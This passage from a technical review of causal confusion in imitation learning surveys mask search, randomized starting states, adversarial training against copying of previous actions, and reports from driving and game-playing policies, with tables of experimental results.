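The paper's own method trains the network's internal activity to match a map of the player's gaze. It gained 27.1% with the digit and 13.0% without it, which is consistent with the method countering the digit's effect in particular. However, it brought the score with the digit up to that of plain cloning without the digit in only four of the 15 games.

### Training one policy for every choice of inputs

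De Haan and colleagues also proposed a way to find which inputs a policy should use. They represent each hypothesis about the causes of the expert's action by a mask $G$, a list with a 1 for each input the policy may use and a 0 for each input it may not. With $n$ inputs there are $2^n$ masks. MountainCar with the previous action added has three inputs, so it has eight masks. Hopper has 14 inputs and 16,384 masks. In these experiments, 30 numbers describe a Pong frame, so there are more than a billion masks.

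Nobody could train a separate policy for each of these, so they train a single network that takes the mask as part of its input:

$$\pi_G(X)=f_\phi([X\odot G,\;G]).$$

The symbol $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, which sets every hidden input to zero. The network also receives $G$ itself, because otherwise it could not distinguish a hidden input from one whose value happens to be zero. During training the mask is random, with all masks equally likely, and the network's parameters $\phi$ minimize the average loss

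$$\mathbb E_G\big[\ell\big(f_\phi([X\odot G,\;G]),\,A\big)\big],$$

where $A$ is the expert's action. The result is a graph-parameterized policy, a whole family of policies in one network. If the mask hides the previous action in MountainCar, the network predicts from position and velocity. If the mask hides everything else, all it can do is predict from the previous action.

The recordings alone don't show which mask is right, so the second stage of the method, targeted intervention, involves either running the policies or querying the expert.

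### Choosing the mask

In the first variant, the researcher draws a mask, runs the corresponding policy for one episode and notes the total reward. After each episode, a linear regression fits the rewards obtained so far with a score $\langle w,G\rangle+b$, which adds up one weight for every visible input. The next mask comes from the distribution

$$p(G)\propto\exp\langle w,G\rangle,$$

so masks that score well come up more often. At the end the method returns the most probable mask, which consists of the inputs with positive weights.

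Suppose, with invented figures for MountainCar, that making the velocity visible raises the reward by 40 on average, making the position visible raises it by 15, and making the previous action visible lowers it by 30. The method then keeps the velocity and position and hides the previous action. It has to estimate only a constant and one weight for each of the $n$ inputs, instead of a separate score for each of the $2^n$ masks. But a linear score can't represent an input that helps only in combination with another, as a position might be of little use without a velocity. Since the search keeps returning to masks that do well, the fit has to be good mainly among those.

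The second variant queries the expert. The researcher runs the policy with random masks, collects the states it reaches, and measures how much the masks disagree about the right action in each state:

$$D(X)=\mathbb E_G\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_G(X),\,\pi_{\text{mix}}(X)\big)\big].$$

Here $\pi_{\text{mix}}$ is the average policy over all masks, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much two probability distributions differ. The expert labels only the states where the policies disagree most, and masks whose policies match these labels get higher scores. In the brake-light example, one such state would have a pedestrian in the road while the light is off. Policies that use the light would drive on and those that use the road would brake, so one label from the expert would be evidence against half the hypotheses.

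This takes far fewer answers than DAgger, because the policies already exist and the answers only have to select one.

Pixels are not separate factors, so for the games the researchers first trained a $\beta$-VAE. This network compresses each image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from them, and its training encourages each number to represent a separate factor. The network used 30 numbers for Pong and Enduro and 50 for UpNDown.

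### Results of the search

On MountainCar and Hopper, running the policies to choose a mask brought the reward close to that of the original version after tens of episodes. The final masks correctly kept the true causes and hid the previous action. A policy trained with random masks but run with every input visible, which amounts to dropout, did better than plain cloning but clearly worse than the policies with chosen masks.

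The researchers also compared their method with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a second network to distinguish the policy's behavior from the expert's and rewards the policy for behavior that this network classifies as the expert's. The policy therefore acts in the environment throughout training. On Hopper, GAIL matched the mask search but took about 1,500 episodes. Its learning curves with and without the previous action did not differ significantly. This fits the theory above, since GAIL evaluates a policy in the situations its own actions produce, where a habit of repeating actions would be detectable. On the Atari games, GAIL never did better than chance.

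Compressing the game images reduced performance, so the fair comparison is with a policy that uses the same compressed images without the digit. The search matched that policy in Pong and UpNDown and improved considerably on plain cloning in Enduro. To check which numbers the search had marked as nuisance in Pong, the researchers replaced them with random values and rebuilt the images. The ball and paddles stayed where they were, and the digit changed or became unreadable. When the researchers instead replaced the same number of values chosen at random, the ball and paddles changed.

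Querying the expert to choose the mask was less effective than using rewards. On MountainCar and Hopper, a few queries closed part of the gap and gave better results than DAgger with the same number. DAgger needed hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar rewards. On the Atari games, querying the expert did not work. De Haan and colleagues suggest that agreement with the expert is an imperfect substitute for reward. A policy can match the expert in most of the selected states and still lose the game because of the few it gets wrong.

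They also tried a method that favors masks that fit the demonstrations with few inputs. It helped in the early episodes on MountainCar and made little difference on Hopper. They left it out for the games because it was hard to train with so many inputs. Nearly all the benefit therefore came from running the policy in the environment or querying the expert.

The method works better when each input holds a single variable. To test this, the researchers applied a fixed random rotation to MountainCar's three inputs, so that each new number mixed position, velocity and previous action. No mask could then hide the previous action without also hiding part of the car's state. After 30 episodes of running the policies, the reward was −145 with the rotation and −137 without it. With 20 expert queries, it was −165 with the rotation and −140 without it. In the standard version of this task, the reward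 is minus the number of steps taken, so the rotation added eight steps in the first case and 25 in the second.

The method did not do well on a wider range of games. Park, Seo and colleagues rebuilt it because the published code covered only MountainCar. Without any interaction, it reached a mean score of 71.7% on the 27 games with the digit, slightly below plain cloning. A hundred episodes of interaction on six games improved it only a little. They attribute this to the difficulty of separating an image into meaningful factors. In their version, a policy could not predict actions from the compressed images better than chance until they added action prediction to the compression network's training. Because this was not the original code, the result is better evidence of how delicate the image part is than of how well the search itself works.

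### Varying the starting state

Both variants of the search need something that recordings lack, either rewards or an expert to consult. Pfrommer and colleagues instead look for the misleading inputs by starting each demonstration in a randomly chosen state, letting the expert take over from there, and looking for inputs that are unrelated to the starting state.

At the first time step, the only possible common cause of the variables is the chance process that initialized the system. The researcher removes that process's influence on the starting state by choosing the state independently. Later in an episode, nearly every variable shares some earlier cause with every other, so nearly all of them are correlated.

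The algorithm takes each observed factor in turn and runs two tests. The first checks whether the factor's value at the first step depends statistically on some variable of the starting state. The second checks whether the expert's actions over the next $H$ steps depend on the same variable. If no variable passes both tests, the algorithm hides the factor. With $S$ for a state variable, $O$ for the observed factor and $A$ for an action, the algorithm keeps a factor if, for some variable and some step $t'\le H$,

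$$S_1\not\perp O_1\quad\text{and}\quad S_1\not\perp A_{t'},$$

where $\not\perp$ means "is not independent of". The tests use Hoeffding's D, a statistic that detects dependence of any shape and not just straight-line correlation. With a thousand demonstrations each test takes milliseconds.

The main theorem shows that, given unlimited demonstrations, this procedure will almost surely never hide an observation that influences the expert, though it may leave some misleading inputs visible. A second theorem shows that randomizing the starting state never makes the algorithm leave visible an input it would otherwise have hidden, and the paper describes a class of systems in which randomizing makes it hide more. It makes sense to prefer leaving too much visible, because a policy that can't observe something the expert relied on has no way to recover it, while a leftover nuisance correlate leaves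 the policy no worse off than plain cloning.

The guarantee requires that the expert follow the same rule at every step, use only observations that come from the true state of the system, and react within $H$ steps. The proofs also assume faithfulness, which failed in the MountainCar data above. The tests avoid the problem seen there because they never condition on the previous state and action.

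Pfrommer and colleagues tested the method on two simulated systems, drawing the previous action into the image. In CartPole, where a cart must balance a pole, a square in the corner changed from green to red according to the last force applied. In Reacher, where a two-jointed arm must reach a target, the position of a red dot encoded the last two torques. At the first step there was no previous action, so the square or dot showed a random value.

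For CartPole, the compression network reduced each image to three numbers, the third of which encoded the color of the square. That number barely depended on any variable of the starting state, so the algorithm hid it and kept the other two. The resulting policy did much better than plain cloning and came close to a policy trained with a white patch over the square. In Reacher, the algorithm's policy also did much better than plain cloning but worse than the policy trained with the white patch, probably because the compression network had not separated the dot cleanly from the rest of the image.

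The method needs new demonstrations from starting states that the researcher chooses, along with measurements of those states, so it can't work from existing recordings alone. It also can't remove a misleading input that is part of the true state, such as a car's speed. The speedometer reading and the driver's next actions both depend on the speed at which the demonstration starts, so the algorithm keeps the reading. Hiding the speed would be a mistake because the driver uses it, but keeping it doesn't solve the inertia problem.

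## Experiments on policies that infer the previous action from observations

De Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the policy's input. Wen and colleagues tested whether cloned policies would still copy the previous action if they had to infer it from ordinary observations. Their 2020 experiments also introduced what became the usual test for copying and a training method meant to prevent it.

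### Six robots without velocities

The experiments use six standard tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In five of them (Hopper, HalfCheetah, the two-legged Walker2d, the four-legged Ant and Humanoid), a simulated body must move forward as fast as possible. In the sixth, Reacher, an arm must reach a target. The expert is a reinforcement-learning policy that receives the full state of the body, including its velocities, while the cloned policies receive only the joint positions.

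A policy can infer how fast each joint is moving from two successive readings, but it can also infer much about the previous action. The researchers therefore compared policies that receive only the current reading with policies that receive the last two, and averaged the reward over five training runs for each.

To check how much the policy with two readings retains about the previous action in Hopper, they trained a separate network to predict the expert's previous action from the policy's internal activity and the expert's current action. The mean squared error was $0.38\times10^{-3}$, compared with $5.00\times10^{-3}$ for predictions from the current action alone. The policy's internal activity therefore contained a close estimate of the previous action, although the policy had not been given that action. This doesn't show that the policy relied on the estimate, since any network that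 computes velocities might pick up the same information.

### Predicting actions from actions

To test for copying, the researchers ran each policy and recorded its actions. They then trained a small two-layer network $\phi$ to predict each action from the nine before it, without any observations, and measured its error on trajectories they had kept out of its training:

$$\epsilon_\pi=\mathbb E\big[\|\phi(a_{t-1},\dots,a_{t-9})-a_t\|^2\big].$$

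They did the same with the expert's trajectories. If a policy copies its previous actions, its actions should be easier to predict than the expert's, so the prediction error should be lower for the policy.

The error in predicting actions was lower for the cloned policy than for the expert in all six tasks. In Hopper, the error was $8.60\times10^{-3}$ for the expert and $1.07\times10^{-3}$ for the cloned policy with two readings. The table gives the errors and the average rewards that Wen and colleagues report. The ratio is the expert's error divided by the cloned policy's, so a higher ratio means the clone's actions are more predictable relative to the expert's.

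| Task | Error, expert | Error, clone with two readings | Ratio | Reward, one reading | Reward, two readings | Reward, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 9.81 × 10⁻² | 2.97 × 10⁻² | 3.3 | −38 | 820 | 1,336 |
| Reacher | 1.46 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.32 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.6 | −79 | −64 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 2.47 × 10⁻² | 0.46 × 10⁻² | 5.4 | 363 | 592 | 2,428 |
| Hopper | 8.60 × 10⁻³ | 1.07 × 10⁻³ | 8.0 | 275 | 293 | 1,780 |
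| Ant | 6.91 × 10⁻² | 0.66 × 10⁻² | 10.5 | 1,300 | 1,750 | 2,348 |
| Humanoid | 6.93 × 10⁻¹ | 0.18 × 10⁻¹ | 38.5 | 587 | 565 | 4,963 |

Some failures also looked like the policy was copying its previous action. One Walker2d agent kept repeating the action that held its right knee straight, never bent the knee to recover its balance, and fell over. Some HalfCheetah agents never started moving, like the car that stays stopped when the light turns green.

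The paper reports an inverse relation between the ratio and the share of the expert's reward that the clone earns, but the relation is loose. Humanoid has the highest ratio and earns only 11% of the expert's reward, while HalfCheetah has the lowest ratio and earns 61%. But Ant has the second-highest ratio and earns 75%, more than any other clone. Six tasks with such different bodies and rewards are too few to establish how much copying reduces reward.

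The second reading raised the mean reward in five of the six tasks, which complicates the usual account that history makes policies worse. The gain in Hopper and the loss in Humanoid were both smaller than the variation between runs, but the HalfCheetah policy went from making no progress to earning most of the expert's reward. Information about velocity evidently helped these policies more than copying hurt them. Looking for copying only where history lowers the reward would have missed it here.

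### Other reasons for predictable actions

A low prediction error does not prove that a policy is copying its previous actions. One reviewer of the paper by Wen and colleagues pointed out that recordings may contain different actions for nearly the same state, and that cloning tends to average them. The averaged actions are smoother than the recorded ones and easier to predict, whether or not the policy uses history.

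A useful control is a cloned policy that receives the full state, with velocities, but no earlier readings. Its actions also turned out to be more predictable than the expert's in all six tasks. In HalfCheetah the error was $3.32\times10^{-2}$, close to the $2.97\times10^{-2}$ of the policy with two readings, and in Reacher the two were practically equal. Most of the gap to the expert in those tasks therefore needs no history to explain it. In Humanoid, the control's error was $6.32\times10^{-1}$, not far below the expert's, against $0.18\times10^{-1}$ with two readings, so averaging explains very little there. (The control isn't perfectly clean, because velocities themselves carry traces of earlier actions.)

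Failure can also make actions predictable. A HalfCheetah that never starts moving will produce nearly constant actions, whatever the cause, and a robot with a perfectly regular gait would be classified as a copier even though it walks well. The test measures how regular the actions are, and copying is only one possible cause. Changing the previous action while holding everything else fixed, as Lee did with the drone, would test for copying more directly, but that is difficult when the previous action isn't a separate input.

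The same group repeated the measurement in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2021), using policies that receive two camera images instead of joint positions. The cloned policies were again more predictable than the expert, but the ratio fell from 8.0 to 1.4 in Hopper, from 3.3 to 1.7 in HalfCheetah and from 5.4 to 3.3 in Walker2d. The last action may be harder to recover from images, though the paper doesn't test this.

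Newer policies can err in the opposite direction. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (Torne, Tang and colleagues, 2025) applied a version of the test with only one past action to three simulated robot-arm tasks. Policies trained by ordinary regression were more predictable than the expert. Diffusion policies, which produce an action by starting from random noise and removing it in steps, were less predictable, with ratios roughly 10 to 100 times lower than the expert's. A long history therefore doesn't by itself make a policy copy its previous actions.

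### An adversary that already knows the current action

Wen and colleagues proposed a way to prevent copying when no input can be deleted. They divide the policy into an encoder $E$, which turns the observation history into a list of numbers $e_t$, and a decoder $F$, which turns $e_t$ into an action. They train a third network, the adversary $D$, to predict the expert's previous action from $e_t$, and they train the encoder to make that prediction fail.

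The simplest version of this would remove too much information from $e_t$. It would train the encoder to remove everything $e_t$ reveals about the previous action, by maximizing the conditional entropy $H(a_{t-1}\mid e_t)$, the uncertainty about the previous action that remains once $e_t$ is known. In the earlier game example, the key keeps its state on 95% of frames. If $e_t$ correctly indicates that the key should be down now, the guess that it was also down one frame ago will be right 95% of the time. The encoder could prevent this only by hiding the correct current action from the decoder.

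The solution is to give the adversary the expert's current action as well, which is why the paper calls it a *target-conditioned adversary*. The encoder then maximizes

$$H(a_{t-1}\mid e_t,a_t).$$

Now $e_t$ can indicate the current action without penalty, because the adversary already has that information. The penalty applies to anything else $e_t$ reveals about the previous action, in particular whether the action has just changed. If the encoder passes on the previous action, the adversary can recover it exactly and the penalty is at its maximum.

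In the game example, this works well for the current frame. The frame's errors are independent, so once the adversary is given the current action, the frame doesn't further help it predict the previous action. An encoder that passes on only the current frame is therefore not penalized.

The penalty works less well for older frames. Suppose the key should now be up. The chance that it was down one frame ago is 5%, but if the previous frame showed "down", the chance rises to 32%. Using that frame therefore incurs a penalty, even though it is legitimate evidence about the game, of the kind the filter described earlier depends on. The expert's past action and the past state of the world are correlated in recordings, so penalizing information about one also penalizes information about the other.

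The complete training objective is

$$\min_{E,F}\max_D\;\mathbb E\Big[\mathcal L\big(F(e_t),a_t\big)+\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_E(e_t)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big)-\alpha\,\mathcal L\big(D(\mu_{e_t},a_t),a_{t-1}\big)\Big],$$

where $\mathcal L$ is the mean squared error.

The term $\mathcal L(F(e_t),a_t)$ is the ordinary behavioral-cloning loss. The last term is the negative of the adversary's error in predicting the previous action. Training adjusts $D$ to maximize the whole expression, which lowers the adversary's error, and adjusts $E$ to minimize it, which raises that error. The weight $\alpha$, which the researchers set to 2, determines how much accuracy the encoder gives up to hide the previous action. Training alternates between the policy and the adversary.

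The term with $\lambda$ is an *information bottleneck*. The encoder produces a mean $\mu_{e_t}$ and a spread for each number in $e_t$, and the decoder receives a random draw from that distribution. The penalty grows as the distribution departs from a standard normal. If the distribution were standard normal for every observation, $e_t$ would carry no information about the observation. Transmitting information therefore increases the penalty, and training favors information that improves the predicted action enough to outweigh the increase. The adversary receives the mean without the noise.

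### What the method gained

The table gives average rewards for the method, versions of it with parts removed, and DAgger. All the cloned policies in the table receive two readings.

| Policy | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Humanoid | Reacher | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 1,750 | 820 | 293 | 565 | −64 | 592 |
| Bottleneck only | 2,030 | 1,260 | 473 | 638 | −70 | 962 |
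| Adversary only | 1,970 | 1,260 | 683 | 696 | −57 | 929 |
| Bottleneck, and adversary without the current action | 1,629 | 795 | 322 | 607 | −55 | 1,310 |
| Full method | 2,150 | 1,250 | 1,086 | 671 | −54 | 1,296 |
| DAgger, 100 queries | 2,090 | 1,080 | 978 | 688 | −52 | 701 |
| DAgger, 1,000 queries | 2,240 | 1,270 | 1,120 | 812 | −15 | 2,170 |
| Expert | 2,348 | 1,336 | 1,780 | 4,963 | −10 | 2,428 |

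The full method got a higher reward than plain cloning in all six tasks. In Hopper the reward rose from 293 to 1,086, closing a little over half of the gap to the expert's 1,780. In Walker2d it rose from 592 to 1,296, against the expert's 2,428, and the robot began to walk on both legs. In Humanoid the reward barely improved and stayed below 14% of the expert's, so either copying isn't the main obstacle there or the method failed to remove it.

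The policies' actions also became less predictable in every task. In Reacher and Walker2d they became less predictable than the expert's, but the policies still earned far less reward than the expert, so a policy whose actions are no more predictable than the expert's can still perform poorly.

Giving the adversary the current action made a large difference in Hopper and HalfCheetah and none in Reacher or Walker2d. The bottleneck alone did surprisingly well, given that it has no information about which variable is the nuisance. It matched the full method in HalfCheetah and achieved about half of the full method's gain in Walker2d. Wen and colleagues attribute this success to a shorter description tending to leave out the previous action. That is plausible, but a simpler representation could also help for reasons unrelated to copying.

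Other ways of handling the history did worse. A recurrent network, which reads the observations one at a time and keeps a running memory, matched plain cloning in HalfCheetah, but its reward was only 190 in Walker2d and −311 in Ant. Randomly hiding the earlier reading during training lowered the reward in five of the six tasks. With 100 interactions, De Haan and colleagues' search over masks got a lower reward than the full method in each of the four tasks where it could run.

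The full method, which uses only recordings, did about as well overall as DAgger with 100 expert queries. With 1,000 queries, DAgger did better in every task, most clearly in Walker2d. (Humanoid needed 100,000 and 500,000 queries instead of 100 and 1,000.) This agrees with the theory that an expert who labels the policy's own states supplies information the recordings lack. The adversary is most useful when no such expert is available.

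### A worse prediction and a better policy

Wen and colleagues also measured how well the Hopper policies predict the expert's actions on held-out demonstrations. Plain cloning had an error of $0.89\times10^{-3}$ and earned a reward of 293. The adversary-only version had an error more than ten times as high, $9.48\times10^{-3}$, but earned a reward of 683. A designer who chose between them by validation error would have picked plain cloning, the policy that copies its previous actions.

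The small diagnostic network predicted the expert's Hopper actions with an error of $8.60\times10^{-3}$ from nine past actions and no observations. This offline metric would rank a predictor that cannot observe the robot's current position slightly above the policy that more than doubled plain cloning's reward.

A high error does not mean that a policy is good either. When the adversary lacked the current action and there was no bottleneck, the error rose to $14.62\times10^{-3}$, but the policy scored lower than the version whose adversary had the current action. The lost accuracy came partly from discarding the shortcut and partly from discarding information the policy needed.

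In a separate comparison, the full method had a higher test loss than plain cloning in all six tasks, not just Hopper. The gap in Hopper was smaller in this comparison, with a loss of 0.0087 for the full method and 0.0049 for plain cloning.

### Images and independent tests

These experiments used short lists of joint positions, a deterministic simulator and an artificial expert. Wen and colleagues write in their conclusion that the improvement in image-based experiments "is not significant yet" and call causal confusion in image-based control an open question.

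In their 2021 paper, which proposes a different remedy, they reran the adversarial method on images with a stronger network and newly tuned settings, and its advantage disappeared. It scored 735 in Hopper, against 740 for plain cloning with history, 534 against 614 in Walker2d, and 270 against 615 in HalfCheetah. In CARLA, a driving simulator, it completed 35.7% of test routes against 33.0%, a difference within the variation between runs. *Resolving Copycat Problems via Residual Action Prediction* later described the 2020 method as limited to low-dimensional state inputs.

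An independent group had mixed results with the adversarial method, even with joint positions. *Regularized Behavior Cloning for Blocking the Leakage of Past Action Information* (Seo, Hwang and colleagues, 2023) compared the method with plain cloning on a scale from 0 to 100. The adversarial method was clearly better in Walker2d, scoring 63.1 against 53.0 with two readings and 81.9 against 63.2 with four. In Hopper it was no better with two readings and worse with four, scoring 36.9 against 47.7. In Ant it scored lower with either history length.

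Seo and colleagues attribute this to the adversarial training. The encoder's penalty depends on the adversary's predictions, so if the adversary is poorly trained, the penalty understates the leak. The encoder can then reduce its penalty while the previous action remains recoverable from $e_t$.

To check for this, they measured how strongly the policy's action depends on the expert's previous action, given the expert's current action. In Hopper with four readings, the adversarial method did not reduce this dependence at any stage of training. The method had worked in the original Hopper experiment, since adding $e_t$ to the current action did not help a newly trained network predict the previous action. The two groups used different demonstrations and history lengths, and the method's success seems to depend on such details.

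Unlike the predictability test, this measure doesn't require running the policy, only held-out demonstrations. Seo and colleagues applied it to plain cloning in four tasks, with training sets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and found that policies that depended more on the previous action scored lower. However, this dependence varied along with the size of the training set, and more data can improve a policy in many other ways.

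## Reports from driving and video-game systems

The experiments described so far came from researchers who were looking for copying. Engineers building driving and game-playing policies have seen the same symptom in ordinary work, when a version with more information about the past predicted the expert better but performed worse. Their reports involve realistic tasks and inputs that nobody altered to cause trouble. The reports are harder to interpret, though, because engineers usually move on to the next version when one fails. Several things may change between versions, and the report often omits the failed version's results.

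### Past positions on a map

In *Off-Road Obstacle Avoidance through End-to-End Learning*, Muller, Ben and colleagues (2005) trained an early driving policy that had no information about the past. The network steered a 50-centimeter off-road truck by predicting a human driver's steering angle from a single pair of images from left and right cameras.

*Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Devin and colleagues, 2019) compared driving with and without the car's past positions as input. De Haan and colleagues cite this comparison as evidence from unaltered inputs. The policy drives in Grand Theft Auto V, a video game with realistic city traffic, and receives a dashboard-camera image and an overhead map of the surroundings. To make the map, the system detects the cars and pedestrians in the image, estimates where they are and which way they face, and draws them as boxes.

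In one version, the map also shows the past positions of the policy's own car. These reveal the car's previous actions, because the trail bends if the car has been turning and bunches up if it has been slowing down.

The game's navigation system served as the expert and supplied 2.5 million frames of driving. The policy chose among nine actions (left, straight or right, each combined with fast, slow or stop). The researchers tested it ten times at each of eight locations absent from the training data. If the car got stuck or stopped moving for 30 seconds, the game's driver took over, which counted as an intervention.

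| Map orientation | Added to the map | Perplexity on held-out data | Distance between interventions | Interventions per 100 m | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of travel | Nothing | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |
| Direction of travel | Past positions | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Direction of travel | Roads | 1.010 | 218.94 | 2.99 | 4.12 |
| North at the top | Nothing | 0.969 | 235.85 | 1.70 | 2.46 |
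| North at the top | Past positions | 0.853 | 96.70 | 2.56 | 6.60 |
| North at the top | Roads | 0.975 | 213.79 | 1.92 | 3.46 |

Perplexity can't be below 1, so these values must be its logarithm, the average log loss. If the logarithms are natural, the drop from 0.989 to 0.834 means the typical probability the policy gave to the expert's action rose from 37% to 43%. But the policy with the lower loss drove about half as far between interventions and had nearly twice as many collisions. Collisions rose even more when the map had north at the top.

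(The columns don't fit together exactly. At 1.30 interventions per 100 meters, interventions would be 77 meters apart, not 269. Averaging over each run separately might explain this, but the differences between rows are safer to use than any single entry. The runs also varied a great deal.)

Wang and colleagues do not mention copying and blame behavioral cloning's tendency to overfit to the expert's data, but the lower loss on held-out data is evidence against ordinary overfitting.

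Adding a road map to the input made the driving worse on every measure, even though the map carries no trace of the car's own actions. Some of the damage from adding past positions may therefore come simply from a busier input. But the map did not lower the loss. Only adding past positions improved prediction while making the driving worse, as copying would. The paper doesn't measure how strongly the policy relied on past positions, so the evidence for copying remains indirect.

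Wang and colleagues left the past positions out of their remaining experiments. ChauffeurNet, another driving policy from the same period, still received them, but they were randomly hidden during training.

### Cars that stay stopped

Codevilla and colleagues found the inertia problem in a policy whose inputs are one camera image, the car's current speed and a navigation command such as "turn left at the next intersection". The policy receives no past frames or actions, but the current speed alone is enough to cause the problem.

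The driving recordings have ten steps per second. A hypothetical 20-second wait at a red light therefore gives 200 frames of a stationary car, and the driver presses the throttle only in the last one. A policy that never accelerates from a standstill is right on 99.5% of these frames. To get the last frame right, a policy has to detect that a small light in the image has turned green.

Codevilla and colleagues measured the problem in the CARLA driving simulator. In their benchmark, NoCrash, the policy drives each of 25 routes in an empty town, in regular traffic and in dense traffic. It succeeds if it reaches the destination in time without a serious collision. They counted a failed route as an inertia failure if the car stood still and the policy made no attempt to use the throttle for at least the last eight seconds before time ran out.

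The share of inertia failures grew as the training data increased from 2 to 100 hours. The paper reports these shares only in charts, but it also lists how often the policy ran out of time after training on 10 and on 100 hours. A car can run out of time for other reasons, such as a wrong turn, so these figures are only a rough guide to inertia.

In a new town with unfamiliar weather and no other traffic, the policy ran out of time on 4% of routes after 10 hours of training data and on 42% after 100 hours, and its success rate fell from 91% to 55%. In regular traffic, timeouts rose from 6% to 28%. There was no such rise when only the town or only the weather was new. In the empty new town with familiar weather, timeouts fell from 13% to 8%.

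The extra data therefore did the most harm where the images were least familiar. A plausible explanation is that the visual cues for starting to move, which the policy had learned in a single town, no longer worked, while a speed of zero was the same everywhere. Its behavior at traffic lights fits this explanation. In familiar conditions, the policy with 100 hours of data crossed 27% of lights on red, compared with 47% for the policy with 10 hours. In the new town and weather, where it also stopped for good more often, it crossed 78% on red, compared with 64% for the policy with 10 hours.

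Codevilla and colleagues attribute the harm to a lack of variety in the data. Most driving consists of a few simple behaviors, and as more driving is recorded, examples of these accumulate faster than the rare events from which the policy would learn something new. All their recordings came from one town and one scripted expert. This lack of variety limits the usual advice to collect more data, which in the theory of Spencer and colleagues works only if the data cover the situations the policy will reach.

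Their remedy trains the network on a second task. A large image network turns the camera image into a list of features, and the policy combines these with the speed reading to choose an action. During training, a separate output predicts the car's speed from the image features alone. The features must then represent things that indicate how fast a car would be going, such as free space ahead, a curve or the state of a traffic light. The speed reading stays in the input, but the policy needs it less.

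The table gives success rates in percent without and with the speed prediction, after training on 10 hours of data.

| Test conditions | Empty town | Regular traffic | Dense traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same town and weather as in training | 92 → 97 | 72 → 83 | 28 → 42 |
| New weather | 98 → 96 | 69 → 77 | 27 → 47 |
| New town | 60 → 66 | 42 → 49 | 12 → 23 |
| New town and weather | 66 → 90 | 54 → 56 | 13 → 24 |

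The success rate rose in 11 of the 12 comparisons. However, a second task can improve a network's image features for reasons unrelated to inertia, and the published comparison reports successes rather than inertia failures. Codevilla and colleagues say they still observed the inertia problem after adding the speed prediction.

The results also depend on chance in training. Two of their policies differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training examples. One crashed into other vehicles more often, while the other tended to stop even when there was no danger and ran out of time more often. They report that the success rate in traffic can change by up to 42% across 12 training runs. The table's averages come from three runs of the benchmark, apparently without retraining, so some of the gain may be luck. The finding that inertia failures increase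 with more data has better support, because they also found it when averaging over four training runs. Prakash, Behl and colleagues (2020) later described several limitations of the benchmark and its evaluation protocol.

### Keys held for many frames

Game-playing policies face a similar problem, because players hold keys down for long stretches. *Playing Minecraft with Behavioural Cloning* (2020) names causal confusion as a known weakness of behavioural cloning. The paper describes an entry that came fifth in a competition with 40 participants. The competition's rules prohibited additional data, which ruled out DAgger.

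Pixels2Play-0.1 is a policy that plays many 3D games from the pixels on the screen, controlling the keyboard and mouse 20 times a second. *Pixels to Play* (Yue, Green and colleagues, 2025) reports that the policy's offline metrics looked good but that it played poorly until its past actions were masked. They attribute the poor play to the policy copying those actions, since players often hold keys for many frames.

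This matches the calculation with the game key, and the researchers made the right change to test it. But they report neither a score for the version that received past actions nor the offline metrics that looked good, and they call their evaluation of the policy mainly qualitative. A reader therefore can't tell how much of the improvement came from the masking.

In the same project, a mismatch between training and playing images was another cause of good offline metrics and poor play. The training videos were compressed but the images during play were not, and the training and playing programs used different functions to shrink the images. The team later described the results of the two functions as visually indistinguishable, yet the difference still contributed to the gap. They reduced the gap by using one resizing function for both programs and by randomly distorting the training images.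 Tests on held-out recordings could not have revealed the fault, because those recordings pass through the same compression and resizing as the training data. A policy can therefore predict well and play poorly because of a flaw in the image pipeline unrelated to causal confusion.

Masking past actions also removes useful information, as Yue and colleagues illustrate with the racing game Need for Speed. During the countdown before a race, the player may shift into gear at any moment. The longer the player has waited, the more likely they are to shift next, but a policy that can't see its past actions can't learn this.

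As a made-up example, suppose the countdown lasts 60 frames, players shift exactly once at a random frame, and the screen doesn't show whether they have shifted. A policy that remembers its actions can shift with probability 1/60 on the first frame, 1/59 on the second if it hasn't shifted yet, and so on up to certainty on the last frame, so it always shifts exactly once. A policy without this memory can do no better than predict 1/60 on every frame. When it plays, it never shifts in $(59/60)^{60}\approx 36\%$ of races and shifts more than once in about 26%.

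As with the thermostat, the right action depends on what the policy has already done. Yue and colleagues accepted the loss from removing the action history because the policy still played adequately, and they expected to restore the history once they had larger models and more data.

### Restoring the action history

They did so in the successor, Pixels2Play. Yue, Salia and colleagues (*Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, 2026) trained it on more than 8,300 hours of human play from over 40 games and released the recordings and the trained models. The models have 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters and a history of 200 steps, or ten seconds.

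At each step, the main network receives the current frame and produces a single summary of the action to take. A smaller network, the action decoder, turns this summary into up to four key presses, a mouse movement and mouse clicks. The main network then receives the action that was actually taken, so that later predictions can use it. A mask prevents each prediction from using the action of its own time step, which is the action it is meant to predict.

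Yue and colleagues restored past actions because the policy then behaves more like a person, in particular by holding an action for several frames before switching. They support this with videos but no measurements. They observed pronounced causal confusion when the main network predicted the actions directly, without the decoder, and when they had little training data. They report that adding the decoder and more data reduced it substantially, but they publish no scores for the versions that failed. They also write that copying becomes worse at higher frame rates, which is consistent with the earlier calculation.

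Their main claim is that larger models and more data make a policy rely more on true causes. They begin with a small version of the brake-light problem. A network receives two binary inputs, one for an obstacle and one for a brake light that shows whether the driver braked on the previous step, plus three inputs of pure noise. The right policy brakes whenever there is an obstacle. They measure what the network has learned by

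$$c=\log p(\text{brake}\mid\text{obstacle, light off})-\log p(\text{brake}\mid\text{no obstacle, light on}),$$

which grows as the network comes to brake for the obstacle and not for the light.

Networks with more layers learned the right policy faster. A purely linear network made no progress, although a linear policy can solve the task perfectly. In theory a single linear layer should eventually learn that policy, so this result is about the speed of learning. Because the obstacle always determines the right action in this task, the experiment shows how training can overcome a shortcut when the inputs are sufficient, but not what happens when the expert knew something the policy cannot observe.

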